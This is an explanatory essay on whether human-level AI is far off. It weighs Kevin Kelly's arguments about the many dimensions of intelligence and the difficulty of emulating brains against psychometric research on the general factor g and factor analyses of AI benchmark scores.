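# The case that human-level AI is far off: many-dimensional intelligence and the difficulty of emulating brains

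## What do the sceptics claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike narrow AI systems, which each do one job, such as filtering spam. Several large companies are trying to build AGI, and some of the people who run them expect it within a few years. Sceptics reply that it is much further off, or that the idea is muddled. They often give two reasons. One is that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, so nobody can simply increase it as if it were a single quantity. The other is that the human brain is far too complex and costly to copy. Drawing a conclusion about when AGI will arrive from either reason is harder than it looks.

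### What people mean by AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can be used almost anywhere human intelligence is needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Unlike Gubrud's definition, most later ones don't mention the brain, which will matter for the argument about copying it.

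The later definitions also measure different things. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten mental abilities, each worth ten per cent, and say that this tests for human-level AI, not economic usefulness. Legg uses two thresholds, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, while "full AGI" covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

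These definitions differ so much that the same models can meet one and not another. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of 57 per cent. Four months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that it does. The two groups could agree about everything the models do and still disagree about whether to call it human-level intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the same kind of dispute over a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in a language model. People largely agreed on what the model had done, but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

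Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She explains that the vagueness mattered less when machines were far from all of them. Machines then improved unevenly, and by 2026 they had met some people's definitions of AGI but were well short of others. If they had improved evenly, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

Forecasts of AGI have a similar problem, because forecasters have different events in mind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when businesses use it widely, and when its effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the whole sector became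 more productive. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour. The objections about brains and about the dimensions of intelligence concern whether a capable system will exist, not how fast it would spread.

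### Language models and scaling

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models. A developer starts with a neural network, a program containing a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer trains it on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. Engineers track this with a number called the loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn in this second stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things.

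Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, more data and more parameters, with much the same method. The results have been regular enough that Sarma and colleagues count them among the few inputs to AGI forecasts with real predictive value. The loss itself is still falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample from the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. (This reflects everything OpenAI changed from one model to the next, so it is not a measure of scaling alone.)

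But the loss is a single number, and people who expect AGI soon assume that many abilities will improve as it falls. Anyone who thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities has reason to doubt that.

### Kelly's essay

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made both objections in his April 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He was responding to the fear that AIs will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and humanity dies out, a scenario that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others took seriously. Kelly argues that this scenario rests on five assumptions that have no evidence behind them, and he offers a counter-claim to each.

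| What believers assume | What Kelly answers |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| Engineers will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
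| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The bottom two rows are mainly about what happens after human-level AI arrives, such as whether a very intelligent machine could cure cancer by thinking, without waiting for slow experiments on living cells. Kelly could be right about both even if AGI arrived next year. The case that human-level AI is far off depends mostly on the claims about dimensions and emulation. The claim about general-purpose minds, which Kelly supports by saying that every design involves trade-offs, adds some support.

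Kelly argues for the many dimensions of intelligence mostly through images. He criticises a graph in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that shows intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius. Kelly compares this line to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists have a better picture of evolution, a disc drawn by David Hillis, with the earliest life at the centre and all living species around the rim. Cockroaches and people are both on the rim, each with some three billion years of successful reproduction behind them. Kelly writes that "there is no ladder" of evolution, and argues that there is none for intelligence either.

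The disc shows that living species have all been evolving for equally long, but not whether some of them are better at thinking. Kelly's stronger argument is that no accepted measurement can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it is dim in other ways. Kelly allows that animals might share some general intelligence, but says nobody has a way to measure it.

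Kelly then applies the same idea to individual minds. Borrowing a phrase from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Kelly describes human minds as "societies of minds", mixtures of deduction, emotional intelligence, spatial reasoning, short-term and long-term memory and more. Other animals have different mixtures, and machines will too. Kelly places the human mixture, which was shaped by what our ancestors needed to survive, in a corner of the space of possible minds rather than at its centre. Kelly compares machine intelligence to artificial flight. Engineers took inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers bolted to a fixed wing, a way of flying that no animal uses.

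Kelly concludes that AI will exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, "extra-human" rather than superhuman, none of them general-purpose, but still predicts that AI will have remade everything in our lives by the end of the century. Kelly rejects the idea of a single mind that surpasses us in every way, though the essay gives it a probability "greater than zero", like a catastrophic asteroid strike. Kelly gives no date for human-level AI and does not argue that it is far away.

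Kelly's essay is also slightly inconsistent. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless, then it makes no sense to call a smarter-than-human AI unlikely. Kelly seems to hold the weaker view that nobody currently has a single measure of intelligence and that the evidence is against finding one. This view is more sensible, but new evidence could overturn it.

Kelly's examples of machine intelligence in 2017 were a calculator and Google's search engine. In late 2026, a single language model can hold a conversation, write software and do mathematics. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, compares the coding ability of the company's model Claude to that of its top engineers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified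 tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Models of this generation are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

### Impossible, ill-defined or far off

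People who doubt AGI tend to get lumped together, but they hold at least three different views.

Some sceptics think human-level AI is impossible. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists two well-known arguments for this view. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose suggested that human thought may depend on quantum effects that digital computers cannot use. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who keeps up a written conversation in Chinese by following a program's rules, without understanding the language. Searle argued that a computer running the program would not understand Chinese either. But the conversation still succeeds, so if AGI means matching what people can do, Searle could be right about understanding and AGI could still be possible.

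Others think "human-level" has no clear meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that saying a machine performs "at the level of a human" lacks a reference point. Humans differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no official list of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of time or equipment. This is right about the bare phrase, but it is much less of a problem once someone chooses a reference point. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, on ten mental faculties, and reporting what share of the sample the system beats on each. Those choices are debatable, but a system that beats the median person on all ten has passed a definite test, and the test doesn't assume that intelligence is one quantity.

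The remaining view is that human-level AI makes sense and is possible, but is many years away. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter accepted that it might happen someday, but doubted it would in the next couple of centuries.

These views don't support each other, and in places they conflict. Human-level AI can't be two centuries away if the term means nothing or if building it is impossible. Different evidence also bears on each view. A working AGI would refute the claim of impossibility, and if it came soon, it would refute Hofstadter's view as well, but someone who thinks the term is empty could see the same machine without changing their mind.

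### The two arguments, premise by premise

Getting from the sceptics' observations to "AGI is far off" takes some extra steps. Here is the argument from the many dimensions of intelligence with those steps included.

- **A1.** Intelligence consists of many abilities that can vary independently, at least in part.
- **A2.** There is therefore no single scale on which a machine reaches human level. It has to match people ability by ability.
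- **A3.** Progress on some abilities does not bring the rest along. More computing power will not lift them all, and a gain in one may cost something in another.
- **A4.** AI systems still fall well short of people on some of the abilities that AGI requires.
- **A5.** Closing those gaps will take many years.
- **Conclusion.** AGI is many years away.

Sceptics also argue that human-level AI is far off because brains are difficult to emulate. An emulation is a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain does.

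- **B1.** Nobody can emulate a human brain now, and nobody will be able to for many years.
- **B2.** Even with a complete description of a brain, computers could not reproduce its thinking at a usable speed and cost.
- **B3.** AGI requires copying the brain, or at least understanding how it works in depth.
- **Conclusion.** AGI is many years away, or will never be practical on computers.

The emulation argument needs B3 and at least one of the other two premises. If only B1 holds, AGI has to wait for neuroscience. If B2 holds, waiting may not be enough, and AGI could be impossible rather than just far off. Kelly argues for something close to B2, claiming that different materials will not support the same kind of thinking in real time.

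But Kelly never argues for B3, and it isn't obvious that Kelly could. Kelly's essay claims that silicon will not produce very *human-like* thought, and treats this as an advantage because thinking differently is what makes AI useful. Aeroplanes are a similar case, since they fly without copying birds. B3 doesn't follow from the usual definitions of AGI either. Burnell and colleagues say they judge what a system accomplishes, not how, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) concludes from the success of language models that brain-like processes are not inherently necessary. A sceptic therefore has to defend B3 as an engineering claim that no other route will work.

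Kelly supplies A1, most of A2 and part of A3 of the argument from many dimensions. The premise about years, A5, has to come from somewhere else, because having many dimensions does not by itself make a goal distant. Strength, speed and precision are separate physical abilities, and machines have passed us in all three, though Kelly points out that no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

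Still, the number of dimensions can push back the date of AGI. If AGI requires every one of several abilities, it arrives only when the slowest does. If there are ten, each with a 90 per cent chance of reaching human level by some given year, and they are independent, the chance that all of them get there is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If they all advance together, the chance is 90 per cent. A looser definition of AGI that requires at least nine of the ten gives about 74 per cent, even when the abilities are independent. So a sceptic who relies on this argument needs the abilities to be both numerous and loosely connected. Psychologists have been measuring how closely mental abilities are connected in people for more than a century.

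## Is intelligence one ability or many?

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between every pair of tests the positive manifold. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. At 0, someone's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and at 1 it predicts the other score exactly. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes the positive manifold as one of the most replicated findings in research on how people differ.

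If the abilities on Kelly's list, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and memory, were unrelated, the correlations between them would be close to zero. If being good at one made people worse at another, some would be negative. The positive manifold therefore counts against the view that the mind is a bundle of unrelated skills, though people can still be good at different things.

### Measuring what tests have in common

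Researchers often measure the strength of the pattern with principal component analysis. They first rescale each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which gives k tests a total variance of k. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across test-takers. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would inflate the variance. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

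Take five tests with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. No test is special, so the first component weights them equally, at 1/√5 each. The variance of this sum is one fifth of the total of all the entries in the table of correlations. The table contains five 1s, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and twenty 0.5s, so the variance is (5 + 10)/5 = 3. The total variance is 5, so the first component accounts for 3/5 of it, or 60 per cent. The other four components get 10 per cent each. For k tests that all correlate at r, the same steps give the first component this share of the variance:

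(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The common element's share depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are related. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 75 per cent for two tests and 51 per cent for fifty. Even five uncorrelated tests give a share of 20 per cent. The common element therefore looks bigger in a short set of tests than in a long one, which matters when comparing studies.

For people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, as Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes. Burkart and colleagues put the figure at around 40 per cent. Psychologists call this common element the general factor, or *g*. (Many of them use factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis that sets aside whatever is unique to each test.)

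A correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of variety between people. If scores follow a bell curve, one third of those who are above average on one test are below average on the other. But *g* is still useful. It predicts school achievement, job performance and health, and Burkart and colleagues report that it does so better than specific abilities on their own. It also doesn't depend much on which tests the psychologist picks. Krakauer cites work in which separately designed sets of tests gave *g* scores that correlated above 0.95.

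### What *g* might be

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain, or the work of a particular brain network. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause the regularity and may not exist.

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone objected that a single factor hides useful information, and preferred to describe the mind with several primary abilities, such as verbal comprehension, skill with numbers and spatial visualisation. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because if the primary abilities are themselves correlated, they have a general factor of their own, and both descriptions can fit the same table of correlations about equally well.

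Most researchers now accept a theory that includes both a general ability and many more specific ones. In 1993 John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged human abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists combined this with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Its best-known broad abilities are fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, and crystallised intelligence, the ability to use what you have already learned. Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on this theory.

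Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences is closer to Kelly's picture. It proposes several relatively independent intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones as well as linguistic, spatial and logical-mathematical ones. The evidence is mostly against their independence. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences on Gardner's list. The linguistic, spatial, logical-mathematical, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all shared a large general factor. The bodily tests were much less related to that factor. So Gardner may well be right that physical coordination is a separate talent, but most of the abilities people ordinarily call thinking are correlated.

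None of this shows that a general ability exists, because *g* can appear without one. Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, half of those each test uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Five such tests would give a first component that accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, as in the example above, even though this mind has no general ability.

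In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate in early childhood and then help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary may find it easier to follow an explanation of fractions. On both this account and Thomson's, *g* is like a share index, which rises when companies do well but doesn't cause them to do well.

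The first premise of the sceptics' argument was that intelligence consists of abilities that can vary independently, at least in part. That is true for people, but its truth depends heavily on the qualification "at least in part". The third premise was that progress on some abilities doesn't improve the rest, and the theories of *g* differ on this. If Spearman was right, anything that raised *g* would improve every ability, whereas if Thomson was right, improving one process would help only with the tasks that use it.

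Attempts to train people haven't settled whether intelligence is one ability or many. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it, correlates with *g* at 0.72 on average. Burkart and colleagues report that training it has sometimes raised general intelligence. But they also report that some training methods don't work, and that people may be learning better strategies instead of becoming more intelligent.

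### Can anyone rank a parrot and a gorilla?

In his best argument against a single scale of intelligence, Kelly names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says no scientific evidence ranks them.

Biologists have looked for *g* in animals, usually by giving many members of one species the same set of tasks. *A Modular Mind?* reports that a general factor accounted for 23 to 44 per cent of the variance in mice. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent across several species. Researchers have also reported general factors in dogs, some non-human primates and, in Flaim and Blaisdell's *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024), pigeons. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that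 researchers still need to check whether the statistical factor measures it, especially in primates.

Their critics doubt that it does. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. One worry is that different tasks may rely on the same simple mechanism. For example, a pigeon that quickly learns to link a coloured light with food will do well on any test that uses coloured lights and food.

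The statistics can mislead too. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that methods like principal component analysis give spurious results when researchers misapply them. The formula above shows one way this could happen. With only five tests, a first component that explains 23 per cent of the variance is barely larger than the one unrelated tests would produce.

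Even if all these factors are real, they don't answer Kelly's argument. A general factor in mice can show which mice do better than others, but not whether a mouse is cleverer than a horse. That requires comparing species, which is harder. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, cites a meta-analysis that found a similar factor across several groups of primates, but cautions that such correlations may have spurious causes. Comparisons like these might eventually produce a rough ranking of primates, but only one of Kelly's eight animals is a primate.

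Fair tests are also hard to design. An animal may fail because it can't see the display well or doesn't want the reward. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that non-human vertebrates show no qualitative differences in intelligence, though they think species differ in degree. When a species seems to lack a kind of thinking that others have, they attribute the result to researchers not accounting for problems like these.

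Kelly considers the possibility that all these animals are equally intelligent and rejects it, because zoology is "full of remarkable differences in how animals think". If Colombo and Scarf are right, many of those differences come from the tests. (Their review doesn't cover the octopus, an invertebrate.) Kelly is right that nobody can put the eight animals in order, but the reason may be as much the state of animal testing as the nature of intelligence.

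Kelly's squirrel is a better example. Burkart and colleagues accept that natural selection can give a species an excellent memory for where it stored food without making it better at anything else. Such an ability can barely show up in factor analysis. If every squirrel remembers its acorns equally well, the ability adds nothing to the variance among squirrels. In people, *g* likewise leaves out whatever nearly everyone can do.

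### AI models as test-takers

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) as the tests. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They thought this factor showed achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallised knowledge and they saw little sign of fluid reasoning.

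Those models are far behind today's, but newer studies also find one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70 per cent, though up to three factors were distinguishable from chance.

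The share was lower, about half, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023. Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar models. A second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and office tasks but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

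Epoch AI has also correlated benchmarks directly, by comparing how they rank the models that took both. The median correlation was 0.73. Pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, agreed about as well as pairs from different categories. (The two medians were 0.68 and 0.79, and Epoch AI's write-up gives them in both orders.)

The studies are easier to compare as average correlations. A share of 75 per cent on ten benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.7, close to Epoch AI's median. A share of 40 per cent on a large set of human tests corresponds to a little under 0.4. So AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than people's scores on different tests.

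### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If benchmarks agree this well, it makes sense to combine them into one number, and Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

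where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and a model two units above scores 88 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The overlaps are enough to compare models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

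The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These figures don't compare the models with people, although they may look like IQ scores.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that this is not really true and that they assumed it for simplicity. It works fairly well in practice, with the formula explaining 71 per cent of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics,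 software engineering and cybersecurity. Because the main index has a single dimension by design, its steady rise is not evidence that intelligence has only one dimension.

### Why models' scores rise together

Krakauer points out that early AI models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison has scores for models from 2019 to 2025.

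Krakauer checked how much this matters, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Krakauer then subtracted from each score what would be expected given the model's release date, and the share fell to 77 per cent, which corresponds to an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.71. So models that do unusually well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others.

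Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers another explanation, arguing that the general factor in such studies is often just a stand-in for how many parameters a model has. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. They also scored higher on the separate factor for a knowledge benchmark, but size made almost no difference to the separate factors for two hard reasoning benchmarks.

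These results partly support the sceptics' premise that more computing power won't improve every ability. Scaling raised the large share of performance that the benchmarks had in common, but did little for most of what was specific to each. Hardy and colleagues also found that some kinds of training that made models better at following instructions were associated with lower scores on the factor for a benchmark of reasoning about stories and puzzles, so there may be a trade-off. Many of the 4,000 entries are variants of a few base models, which makes the sample less varied than its size suggests. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had submitted each model, but this only partly corrects the problem.

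Models also share much of their training text, and developers know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies every task, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

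The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict text, beat specialised programs at one language task after another. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. But even in that world, abilities can keep improving together as long as someone pays for the work on each one, so it helps the sceptics' case less than it first appears. An ability that developers couldn't improve by spending money would slow AGI down, but correlations between existing benchmarks can't show whether one exists.

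### Is the general factor breaking up?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked. To avoid mixing old and new models, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the same benchmarks as before except the science one.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
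| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, companies were mostly building bigger models with the same methods. In the last period, they released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging that separated skill at long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall.

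The fall to 64 per cent rests on four models, too few for the usual statistical test, and Krakauer calls the second dimension only suggestive. The fall could also have happened because, by late 2024, the best models were close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks. When all the models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, so the correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as ever. The earlier drop, from 92 to 80 per cent, rests on seven or eight models per period and is somewhat better evidence that companies had begun to specialise.

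Krakauer also claims to find trade-offs beneath the general factor, with gains in one ability coming at the expense of another. With the first component removed from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. But removing that component would produce almost the same average whatever the models were like. The component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to be about −1/4.

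But competition mathematics and advanced science stayed positively correlated, at 0.59, and so did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. These pairs look like the middle layer of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, where related abilities are grouped beneath a general one.

### Comparing models with people

A strong general factor among models doesn't mean that they have a human-like balance of abilities. For example, three models might score 70, 80 and 90 on a test of knowledge, and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of visual puzzles. The two tests would correlate perfectly, and one component would account for all the variance. But if the average person scores 50 on both, every one of these models is far better than the average person at the first test and far worse at the second. Correlations don't depend on average scores, so they can't show how the models compare with people.

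The example shows that models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have uneven abilities, because the factors describe how models differ from each other and the unevenness describes how they differ from us. The ADeLe Team, which developed a way of scoring AI on 18 capabilities chosen in advance, thinks these two claims are inconsistent. Its stronger objection is that factor analysis can't find an ability that all current models have, or that all of them lack, because such an ability creates no differences between models. This is the squirrel problem again, since the general factor would look just as strong if every model were very bad at something essential to AGI.

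*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also points out that the general factor of intelligence, *g*, is a property of a population and doesn't measure how wide a range of things any one member can do.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, to measure more basic abilities than their ten benchmarks do. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. In the spatial working memory test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without rechecking ones they have already ruled out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, they sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. The researchers gave the tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best of late 2025. The human comparison groups for most of the tests had only nine or eleven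 people.

The best models matched or beat people on all three tests when the tests were in text, but they found images harder. On the memory test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image, even though the text added no information. People did better with images on Raven's matrices, scoring about 81 per cent on the usual images (in an earlier study) and 44 per cent on a text version. For eight of the ten models, the hardest versions of the tests were not the ones people found hardest, and in some cases the pattern was reversed.

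These tests also bear on whether the general factor extends to unfamiliar tasks. Models' averages across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, which favours the "deep" world. The image version of Raven's matrices alone correlated with the standard benchmarks at only 0.09. That figure comes from ten models at most, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is little more than a reason to run the test on more models.

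The correlations weaken the argument that AGI must be distant because it needs so many abilities. If ten independent abilities each have a 90 per cent chance of reaching human level by a given date, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent. If they are correlated at 0.7, roughly the level between benchmarks, the chance is about 69 per cent, assuming normal distributions. But this calculation uses the correlation between models' scores in place of the correlation between the dates when abilities reach human level, which nobody has measured. It also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and a sceptic will expect the slowest abilities to be among those that don't.

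## If intelligence has many dimensions, can a machine be smarter than a person?

Kelly argues that intelligence has more than one dimension, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. The premise is sound, since people's abilities vary independently to some extent, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The computer scientist Ed Felten explains why with an example from baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and with power. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at each of these, so they are all better centre fielders than Felten, however the skills are weighted.

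### Dominance

This relation is usually called dominance. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. To check for dominance, you only need to know which agent, if either, is ahead on each dimension, not how far ahead it is or how much the dimension matters. An AI that dominated a person across the abilities that make up intelligence would be smarter than that person, however many abilities there were.

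A reader of Felten's post objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but don't understand as well what makes up intelligence. This matters because whether one agent dominates another depends on which skills are on the list. If each agent is better at something, adding skills will never make one dominate the other, but if one does dominate, a single added skill can end its dominance. For example, no human dominates a squirrel if the list includes the memory for several thousand acorns that Kelly describes in squirrels.

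The chance of dominance also depends on how closely the abilities are related. If two people are picked at random and compared on ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them is ahead on all ten is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 per cent. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the chance is 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent. This is the same as the chance that a particular one of eleven numbers, drawn independently from the same distribution, is either the highest or the lowest. So the general factor, *g*, makes dominance between people fairly common. But an AI isn't a random member of the human population, and its chance of dominating someone could be quite different.

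If machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions. For quite a while, machines will be better at some aspects of intelligence and people at others, as has been true for years. Felten still thinks it almost certain that machines will surpass us eventually, and quite possible that they will do so within our lifetimes. This could happen even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims are right, because a machine can outperform a person without thinking like one or having unlimited intelligence.

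### When neither side dominates

Today's AI models don't dominate people, so comparing them is harder. Here are some invented scores for a person and two machines.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Visual puzzles | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 70 | 63 | 65 |
| Machine A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 67 | 58 |
| Machine B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 83 |

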